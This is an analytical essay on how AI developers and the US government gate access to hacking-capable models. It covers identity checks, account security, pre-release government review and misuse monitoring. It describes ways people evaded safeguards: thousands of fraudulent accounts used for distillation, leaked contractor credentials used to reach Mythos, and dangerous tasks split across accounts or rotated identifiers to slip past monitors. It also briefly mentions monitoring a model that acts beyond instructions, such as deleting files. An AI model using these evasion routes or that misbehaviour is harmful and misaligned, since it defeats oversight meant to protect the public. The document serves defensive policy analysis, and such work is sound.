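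Other limits depend on the customer to enforce them. OpenAI warns developers that its approval doesn't define what is allowed on a particular job. If an AI agent can take sensitive actions, the customer's own software should check each one against the agreed scope before it runs, refuse anything unauthorised, and pause for a person to decide unclear cases. A careless customer might skip these checks, and a dishonest one would. The contract gives customers some reason to comply, because OpenAI can suspend access without a refund and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. These terms will deter an established security company far more than a criminal using a shell company with no assets.

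A written scope is still useful because the developer can compare an account's behaviour with it. If a company said it would analyse malware and its staff start probing a water utility, a reviewer can ask why.

### Protecting the account from thieves

A thief who takes over an approved account bypasses the checks its owner passed. Passwords are a poor defence because people can be tricked into entering them on a fake login page, along with any codes sent by text message. A passkey prevents this because it is a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine website.

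From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI later required individuals to have a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September, though OpenAI's help page now gives existing members until 1 October.

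The physical key matters because a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager may sync to other devices, and somebody could copy it from one of them. The secret on a qualifying hardware key never leaves the key. According to an article published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, this makes compromised accounts much harder to create and resell. An owner can still lend the key to a friend, and it offers little protection if malware is already running on a computer where the owner has logged in.

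Software usually logs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace these keys at least every seven days. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but a week is still long enough to do harm with a model that can write a working exploit overnight. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant logins, as it already does for the higher levels. Red Team customers also attest that they run background checks on staff, use devices the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network traffic. OpenAI accepts requests for its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

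Strong security makes honest mistakes harder to fix. A user who loses their sign-in methods has to use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours, and one who also loses the recovery keys may never get the account back. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April says their work email address wasn't eligible for the new login system. On OpenAI support's advice, they opened a personal account and passed the Persona check, but were then told that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that the account was ineligible.

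### How people have got round the checks

The largest known failures involved accounts that looked ordinary individually. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude without permission. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced them as Anthropic banned them, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

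Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Different accounts kept sending near-identical requests, thousands in total, aimed at the same narrow skill. The company then traced the accounts using IP addresses and other metadata (technical details attached to each request), sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Signals Anthropic reported |
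|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

A developer can look for shared payment methods when customers sign up. Most of the other signals appear only once the accounts are active, so even a thorough check at sign-up would have missed them.

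Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic alleged in a letter dated 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. If Anthropic is right, one company obtained far more exchanges after the checks were tightened than three had obtained before. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, notes that the requests looked innocuous and that US export controls don't cover this kind of copying.

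OpenAI has had similar trouble with users in blocked regions. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* describes a small set of accounts, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT about US persons and the locations of federal buildings, then wrote emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations. These users got answers from the model despite any location checks OpenAI had in place.

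Legitimate resellers also make checking harder. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. Anthropic handles this by having cloud customers link their accounts and apply to Anthropic directly. This adds work for the customer, but Anthropic, rather than the reseller, decides who qualifies for access.

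The best-known failure to control access to a restricted model involved a contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, and said it had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems.

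Bloomberg learned of the access from a person who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring hadn't detected the group. The group had avoided using the model for hacking, so the classifiers would have had little to flag.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen with so many people at the partner companies. But the Discord group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a shorter list of partners wouldn't have kept it out. Tying the credentials to a device the contractor controlled might have stopped the group, but rechecking the contractor's passport wouldn't have, since the credentials belonged to a real worker. Lindner also claimed that China must already have breached the model if a Discord group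 could, but this is speculation.

Theft of an account by an outsider would be even harder to spot from the application file, because the name and the approval would both be genuine. The developer has to notice a change in the account's activity, such as a login from a new country or a sudden interest in a different kind of target. OpenAI also relies on customers to notice, and its terms require them to report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

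### The privacy objection

Identity checks require people to hand over some of their most sensitive information. Techzine points out that a company checking identities may store a scan of the ID, a photo or video of the user and a template of their facial geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. If this data is stolen, users can't change their face as they would a password. Identity checks also end anonymity. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to link a passport to an account that holds their questions, even if they trust the developer today.

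Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie in encrypted form, and that Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems. It promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, and says it asks for the minimum needed. These promises protect fairly well against misuse by Anthropic, but less well against a break-in at Persona or a court order, since Anthropic says it will share the data where the law requires it. In its explanation, Anthropic also doesn't say how long Persona keeps the images.

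A more basic objection is that the checks burden honest people while organised fraudsters get through. The Alibaba allegations lend this some support. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the extra information isn't expected to prevent all misuse, but defends it as one safeguard among several. That defence is convincing for a model that can break into well-protected systems, because keeping out even some attackers is worth a few minutes of a penetration tester's time, but it is much less convincing when someone wants help with a cover letter. So far Anthropic requests ID only for "a few use cases", but these include routine "platform integrity checks", which could include people who never asked for anything dangerous.

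Developers could reduce the risk by having the company that checks identities pass on only the result and delete the images after a fixed period. Anthropic already does something close to the first of these. Early deletion would make a data breach less damaging, but it would leave Anthropic with less evidence when a user appeals or when someone it has banned returns under another name.

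## Agreeing a release with government beforehand

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who would get a new model first. The US government now takes part in that decision when a model is unusually good at hacking. No law requires a developer to consult officials before a launch. But in June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and developers have since had a strong reason to agree releases with officials beforehand.

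### What a developer and officials arrange

Evaluators need the model early enough for the developer to fix the problems they find, and preferably in two versions. One has its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure how much damage the model could do if somebody bypassed them. The other is the version customers will get, which evaluators can use to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass. If they test only the customer version, a dangerous model can look harmless because it refuses most of their requests.

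The developer should also give the government its test results, including any jailbreaks it hasn't fixed. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A government team is unlikely to match that, so it will probably learn more by checking the developer's results and trying different attacks than by repeating the search.

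Evaluators who don't know a model well may underestimate its capabilities, for example by giving it poor tools or too little time. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6, and they stayed there during the tests. Such help is useful as long as the evaluators still choose the tests.

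The company and the government may also agree on a list of first customers. Officials may know that one applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or that a water utility urgently needs help with its software. But consulting officials gives them influence over which companies get a head start on their competitors.

It also helps to agree on who can declare the review finished. Two White House offices, the Commerce Secretary and CAISI all had some part in the GPT-5.6 release. When several offices are involved, a developer should ask for one named official who can speak for all of them. Otherwise it may satisfy one office and then get further questions from another.

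### The CAISI testing agreements

By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had standing agreements with CAISI. CAISI renegotiated the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The three newer agreements cover testing, as well as joint research on what frontier models can do and how to secure them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

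A standing agreement should save time, because the two sides don't have to renegotiate confidentiality and access for each model. But it gives a developer little protection from the rest of the government. Anthropic had an agreement when the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, issued the June order against Anthropic's models. OpenAI had been working with CAISI for nearly two years when the White House asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6.

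### What the June order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after weeks of argument inside the administration about how strict it should be. CBS News reported that he had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, the unsigned draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30 days.

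The White House order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

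Only hacking ability determines whether the order covers a model. The NSA director judges that ability using classified tests, after consulting officials including the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, though CAISI could presumably still test it under its own agreements.

Many proposals for regulating AI use the computing power spent on training as the threshold instead. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, this appeals because a developer can measure computing power and knows the figure before training starts. But a developer can stay just under the limit, or make a model much more capable afterwards with cheap additional training. Testing what a model can do avoids both problems, but a developer can't run a classified test by itself, so it may not know whether the order covers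 its model until it asks.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. It doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before everyone else. A developer that followed every step could therefore spend a month with the government and several more weeks with partners before it could sell the model generally.

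The order also doesn't set out what happens if officials dislike what they find. It has no pass mark, appeal or penalty, so a developer can't be punished under it for refusing a review. It rules out a mandatory licence and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer can't use it to sue if a review takes too long.

CAISI isn't mentioned. The agencies only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of the institute that houses CAISI. Yet CAISI carried out the extra testing of GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, while the agencies were still designing the framework.

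### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, and that officials had been able to preview GPT-5.6's capabilities.

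The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's blunter account, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval. The same day, Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, The Information reported.

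Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The model was below "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. Officials may therefore step in even when a model is below the developer's own highest threshold.

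The preview began on 26 June through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) puts the number of customers at roughly 20. OpenAI did not name any of them.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation, which would mean the company chose them. AsiaOne says that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays The Information's report that the administration would approve customers case by case, and adds that the criteria for approval were unclear. Techopedia traces the report to an internal OpenAI memo. If the memo is accurate, officials could veto individual customers, and OpenAI's public statement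 understated their role.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and network defenders. It accepted the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. In his memo, Altman told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

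His estimate was about right, as OpenAI released all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Before the release, CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI's experts met officials, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* notes that the wait was well under 30 days. But by 9 July OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials for at least four weeks, since before 12 June.

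A White House official disputed that the government had given any permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the tests and meetings as voluntary.

The two-week delay was modest, and OpenAI used the preview to find out whether its safeguards were interfering with legitimate work. The delay also made the public safer only if the extra tests led OpenAI to fix something. A short public summary of what evaluators tested and what the developer changed would let outsiders judge this without giving attackers much help.

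### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework at the start of August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, and went through it with companies the next day. Three sources told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was likely to set the rules for early government access, including those on confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against rogue insiders.

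AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know how the review works. Smaller developers have good reason to object, because a start-up without those details can't plan a launch around the review, while its larger competitors can. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Open-source developers arguably need to know the rules most, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

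Critics with different politics wanted the text released. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". It also reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared the closed process would produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, said the framework can't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

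The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might give attackers ideas. But these reasons don't apply to deadlines, the names of the responsible offices or the way a developer can contest a decision, so the government could publish all of these and keep the tests classified.

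Outsiders have learned little about the framework by other routes. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the records and sued for them, and the government released 132 pages in response. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that basic matters remained unclear, including which models it covers.

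This makes it hard to say how later models were reviewed. In September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive". OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group. The review may have led to that decision, but the model's "Critical" rating was reason enough for OpenAI to make it without being asked. The public may never learn how other models were reviewed, because neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

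Officials have remained interested in who gets new models first since GPT-5.6. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official again replied that the White House doesn't approve releases. Anthropic openly involves the government in reviewing applicants for its highest level of access to Mythos 5.2.

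### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems nobody meant them to enter.
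2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, which deals only with hacking, but none of its four layers requires a company to show a model to officials before releasing it. The auditors report to the company's board. A developer could still use a good audit to speed up a government review, since officials would have less to check.

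The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing. A company that hires and pays its own auditor, and helps decide what the auditor measures, can get a flattering report without anyone lying. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but the law sets accounting standards and auditors can lose their licences.

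The first deadlines were set at a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also aim to meet by the end of January to review compliance. This order is awkward because companies will be choosing auditors up to a month before they settle the standards to audit against. The first board reviews will therefore probably show whether each company has set up the right teams, but are much less likely to show whether its safeguards work.

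The table shows that different companies have joined each arrangement. The middle column lists the companies that AI Now Institute names, and there may be others.

| Developer | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Named as knowing the framework | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
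| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

On paper, the administration's position is strong. The June order bars the use of its framework as a mandatory licence, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory scheme would need legislation, and that the courts would quickly stop the president from imposing one by order alone.

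Critics answer that the government already has another law it can use. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the June order against Anthropic relied on export-control law, which had not been applied to a model in this way before. A court might eventually reject this use of the law, but a developer that has just lost its best product can't easily wait for a ruling.

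Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October list of open questions, makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that its treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent opponent of Trump, but people elsewhere in politics reached the same conclusion. On the day OpenAI's preview began, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as an involuntary preapproval scheme.

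The process is legally voluntary, but for models as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 it is close to a licence requirement. If OpenAI had refused the request, it might have launched without trouble, as the White House's statement implies. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, and the Commerce Secretary, who had signed the order to withdraw them, was personally asking whether everyone had approved GPT-5.6. Few companies would have risked refusing. The process probably is voluntary for the great majority of models, which officials have shown no sign of wanting to hold back.

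Even if this amounts to licensing, a government has good reasons to examine, before criminals get it, a model that can break into computer networks. Conner accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict such a model. The more serious complaint is that developers and the public get the burdens of licensing without its usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Without these, an official could delay a company for political reasons or give a favoured business early access, and outsiders couldn't tell. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

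The argument for an informal process is that it can be quick. OpenAI went from preview to general release in 13 days, and officials could adapt the process to a kind of model they had hardly dealt with before. A law takes far longer to pass and may be out of date by then.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals now in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

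- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the current approach.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
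- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

Until one of them passes, the administration could remove much of the objection by publishing its deadlines and giving written reasons whenever it asks a developer to delay.

### Sharing models with other governments

American developers also give foreign evaluators access to models, above all the UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-5.6's safeguards. Conner's list of questions includes whether the framework limits this access. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and the UK didn't respond.

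The order doesn't forbid sharing a model abroad, but it suggests that the US government would see a covered model before other trusted partners do. If the UK institute counts as one of those partners, it could have to wait up to 30 days, leaving it less time to find problems before the launch. The framework's confidentiality rules might also restrict what a developer can tell one government about another's findings.

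Export controls could be a bigger obstacle. In the June order, the Commerce Department treated giving a foreigner access to a model as an export, even if the model never left American servers. On that reading, a developer whose model was under such an order would need a licence before giving a British evaluator any access to it.

Delaying foreign evaluators would also hurt the United States. The UK institute's jailbreak reports on GPT-5.6, for example, showed OpenAI what to fix. Altman said in September that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models improve. Before handing over a model, a developer that wants to keep working with foreign institutes should get written answers from American officials about which foreign evaluators may test it, when they can start and what the two governments may tell each other.

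## Reviewing accounts once they are in use

Once a model is on sale, the developer has to find the few people who misuse it among a very large number who don't. Checks at sign-up help only a little, because most customers of a general-release model never show ID, and a customer who passed every check may later have their account stolen. So the developer also has to judge accounts by how they are used.

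### Following one request through OpenAI's system

Suppose somebody with an ordinary account asks GPT-5.6 Sol to find several flaws in a company's remote-login server and join them into a working attack. OpenAI handles such a request in up to five steps:

1. The fast classifier picks out the request because it concerns cybersecurity. It judges only the topic, so it would also pick out a student's question about how websites store passwords.
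2. The slower reasoning model blocks the answer, because chaining flaws into an attack is too risky for users outside the trusted access programme.
3. If the account has reached a set level of risk, automated systems examine it more deeply, including the user's other relevant conversations.
4. In some cases, a person reviews the account.
5. OpenAI chooses a response, which can be anything from extra monitoring to a ban.

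The student's question would go no further than the second step. The would-be attacker's request might not either if it was the only one of its kind, because OpenAI reserves the later steps for accounts that repeatedly raise concerns.

OpenAI doesn't publish the risk levels that trigger a review. They differ between products, and OpenAI expects to keep changing them. Keeping them secret makes sense, because attackers who knew the thresholds would stay just below them. But it also means that honest security researchers can't tell how close their accounts are to a review, and outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are sensible. OpenAI was still using the same steps for its next flagship in September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

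### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI has several responses to choose from, and a mistake costs an innocent user far more with some of them than with others.

| Response | What changes for the user | Likely harm if the user is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Nothing they would notice | Some loss of privacy |
| Stricter blocking | More refusals on sensitive subjects | Interrupted work |
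| Invitation to apply for trusted access | A chance to get fewer refusals after passing checks | Time and personal data spent on the application |
| Loss of advanced cyber or biology abilities | Other work continues | Specialist work stops |
| Suspension or ban | All access ends | Serious for a business that depends on the model |

When the evidence is weak, it makes sense to start with the milder responses near the top of this table. They do little harm if they are mistaken, and the user's reaction gives the developer more evidence. A penetration tester invited to apply for trusted access will often do so, whereas someone who ignores the invitation and rewords the blocked request twenty times looks much more suspicious. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" in fields where defence and attack look alike, and accepts that its systems will flag some valuable defensive work.

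OpenAI made its stricter blocking more precise with GPT-6 Astra by training the model to work with two sets of limits. It applies the more cautious set to accounts it considers higher risk. Under these limits, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context on these users. A customer under suspicion can therefore keep using Astra for tasks such as spreadsheets while OpenAI gathers more evidence.

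According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business whose biology or chemistry requests through the API repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the business's access to the model. The week gives an honest business time to find out which of its users is making the requests. It is also a long time to leave an attacker connected, although the real-time blocks still apply during it.

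For cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily remove a customer's access while it reviews the activity. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends. OpenAI says it is still adjusting these systems, which may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

### Acting against one end user

When a business passes on requests from thousands of its own users, OpenAI uses safety identifiers to tell the users apart. The business attaches a code to each request, and each user's code stays the same. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing the user's email address or username, which turns it into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. If forty suspicious requests carry the same code, OpenAI can see that they came from one user, but only the business can match the code to a name.

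If a business doesn't supply identifiers for its users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation over suspicious cyber activity. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. For suspicious biology or chemistry activity, OpenAI may first delay that user's answers until they pass extra checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it blocks the identifier completely.

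OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is a poor design for a system that makes mistakes. A business could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a business that follows the rules has no good way to help that user.

Identifiers are also optional, and they work only if the business is honest and competent. A dishonest business could generate a new identifier for every request, which would make one busy attacker look like hundreds of occasional users. Businesses that let people try a product without logging in can send a session code instead, but a user could probably get a new code by starting a new session. A person who uses two businesses' products will usually have a different identifier at each, so their requests won't look connected.

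Anthropic offers a similar scheme, also optional. It recommends that businesses require their customers to create an account before using Claude, and that they warn, slow down or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules. This is good advice, because the business often knows far more about its users than the AI developer does. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals would quickly see that a question about ventilator firmware came from an account not linked to any hospital.

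### How often a flag is right

OpenAI published recall figures for its fast classifier and reasoning model working together. The cybersecurity figures changed slightly between the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, and the version for the general release on 9 July.

| What the system checked | Cyber, 26 June | Cyber, 9 July | Biology, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.6% | 80.6% | 94.8% |
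| Prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| Answers | 81.0% | 79.8% | 89.7% |

Some of the test examples were borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic. Others were conversations that OpenAI's technical investigators chose because the system should catch them. OpenAI made up the rest to cover kinds of misuse it hadn't seen in practice. OpenAI employees and experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

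If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, then checking prompts as well as answers raises recall only from 79.8% to 80.6% in cybersecurity, and by about five percentage points in biology. The small gain in cybersecurity suggests that the system misses mostly the same conversations whether it checks the prompt or the answer.

Because misuse is rare, most single flags are wrong, which creates a lot of work for reviewers. A hypothetical developer has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its automated system flags 80.6% of the malicious accounts and an assumed 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful stage keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the mistaken ones. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each case.

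| Hypothetical result | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 806 | 725 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 42% |
| Staff time to review every flag | About 33,600 hours | About 575 hours |

At the June recall of 81.6%, 816 malicious accounts would be flagged after the first stage and 734 after the second, and 42% of the final flags would still be correct.

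If this many flags arrived every week, the developer would need about 840 full-time reviewers without the second stage and about 14 with it. Even a rich company would struggle to hire and supervise 840 people whom it trusts to read customers' private conversations. But the second stage also drops 81 malicious accounts that the first stage had caught, so the two stages together miss 275 of the 1,000.

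Reducing false positives would help reviewers much more than raising recall. Even if the first stage caught every malicious account, only 1% of its flags would be correct. If it instead cut its false positive rate to 0.01%, about 7.5% of its flags would be correct, and reviewers would have roughly a tenth as many cases.

More than half of the accounts still flagged after the second stage belong to innocent people, so banning them automatically would be unfair. Stricter blocking would be reasonable while a person reviews the account. A review takes 20 minutes on average, but a serious investigation can take days, so reviewers should start with the accounts that could do the most harm rather than those that have waited longest.

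OpenAI measured recall on individual pieces of content, but the example applies it to accounts. An account that sends many harmful requests gives the system many chances to catch it. If each chance were independent, a system with 80.6% recall would catch at least one of three harmful requests more than 99% of the time. In practice, a jailbreak that gets past the system once can probably get past it again.

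False positives also add up over an account's life. At a rate of 0.1% per request, a harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of at least one mistaken flag. If developers reviewed every account with at least one flag, they would mostly be reviewing their busiest customers. A better trigger is the share of an account's requests that are flagged, along with how serious the flags are.

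### Patterns that no single request reveals

Some misuse doesn't produce any obvious flags. A user might ask one day how a certain industrial controller checks passwords, ask the next day for a script that finds devices on a network, and later ask for a polite email to an engineer at a water company. Each request is ordinary, and the model should probably answer it, but together they look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps like these across sessions, accounts and products.

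Reviewing whole accounts is useful because serious misuse tends to involve repeated requests. In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems specific to their own experiment, so it worries less about a single harmful answer. Frequent refusals and bans would keep interrupting the attacker, even if no single safeguard stopped them.

In 2025, Davis Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for attacks that split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. They found that these attacks worked well against existing safeguards, and that defences that keep track of a user's earlier requests were promising. The same year, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested a lightweight monitor that checks the conversation so far instead of only the latest message. Their best version stopped 93% of these attacks.

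That result is encouraging for long conversations, but the monitor has to see the pieces together and in order. An attacker can ask each question from a different account. The developer then has to link the accounts, as Anthropic did when it traced the laboratories copying Claude.

Technical choices can also keep a company from linking requests. OpenAI runs a separate monitor to detect when Astra acts outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. Some API requests carry nothing that ties them to a conversation. The monitor still checks these requests, but it can't assemble them into a complete history or pause the conversation automatically. A system that looks for misuse by people would have the same difficulty with requests it can't connect.

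Reviewing patterns also carries a risk, because the more conversations a reviewer can combine, the easier it is to find a sinister story in them. A novelist writing about a terrorist attack and a safety engineer at a chemical plant may both ask a strange collection of questions over a month. Before reviewers ban anyone because of a pattern, they should therefore have to write down the innocent explanation that fits best and the evidence against it.

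### What 30 days of records make possible

A developer can only find a pattern across requests if it has kept a record of earlier ones. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and they may include prompts, answers and classifier results. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. If an investigator confirms that an account is malicious, they can use these logs to see what else it did and to search for other accounts that sent similar requests.

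Under zero data retention, an investigator has no stored conversations to search. OpenAI's systems still check each request as it arrives and can count how many they flag, and OpenAI may limit a customer with too many flagged requests. But the developer can't go back and connect requests that looked harmless at the time, so attacks split across several requests are particularly hard to detect. OpenAI also applies extra blocks to individual requests from these customers, so they may see more refusals.

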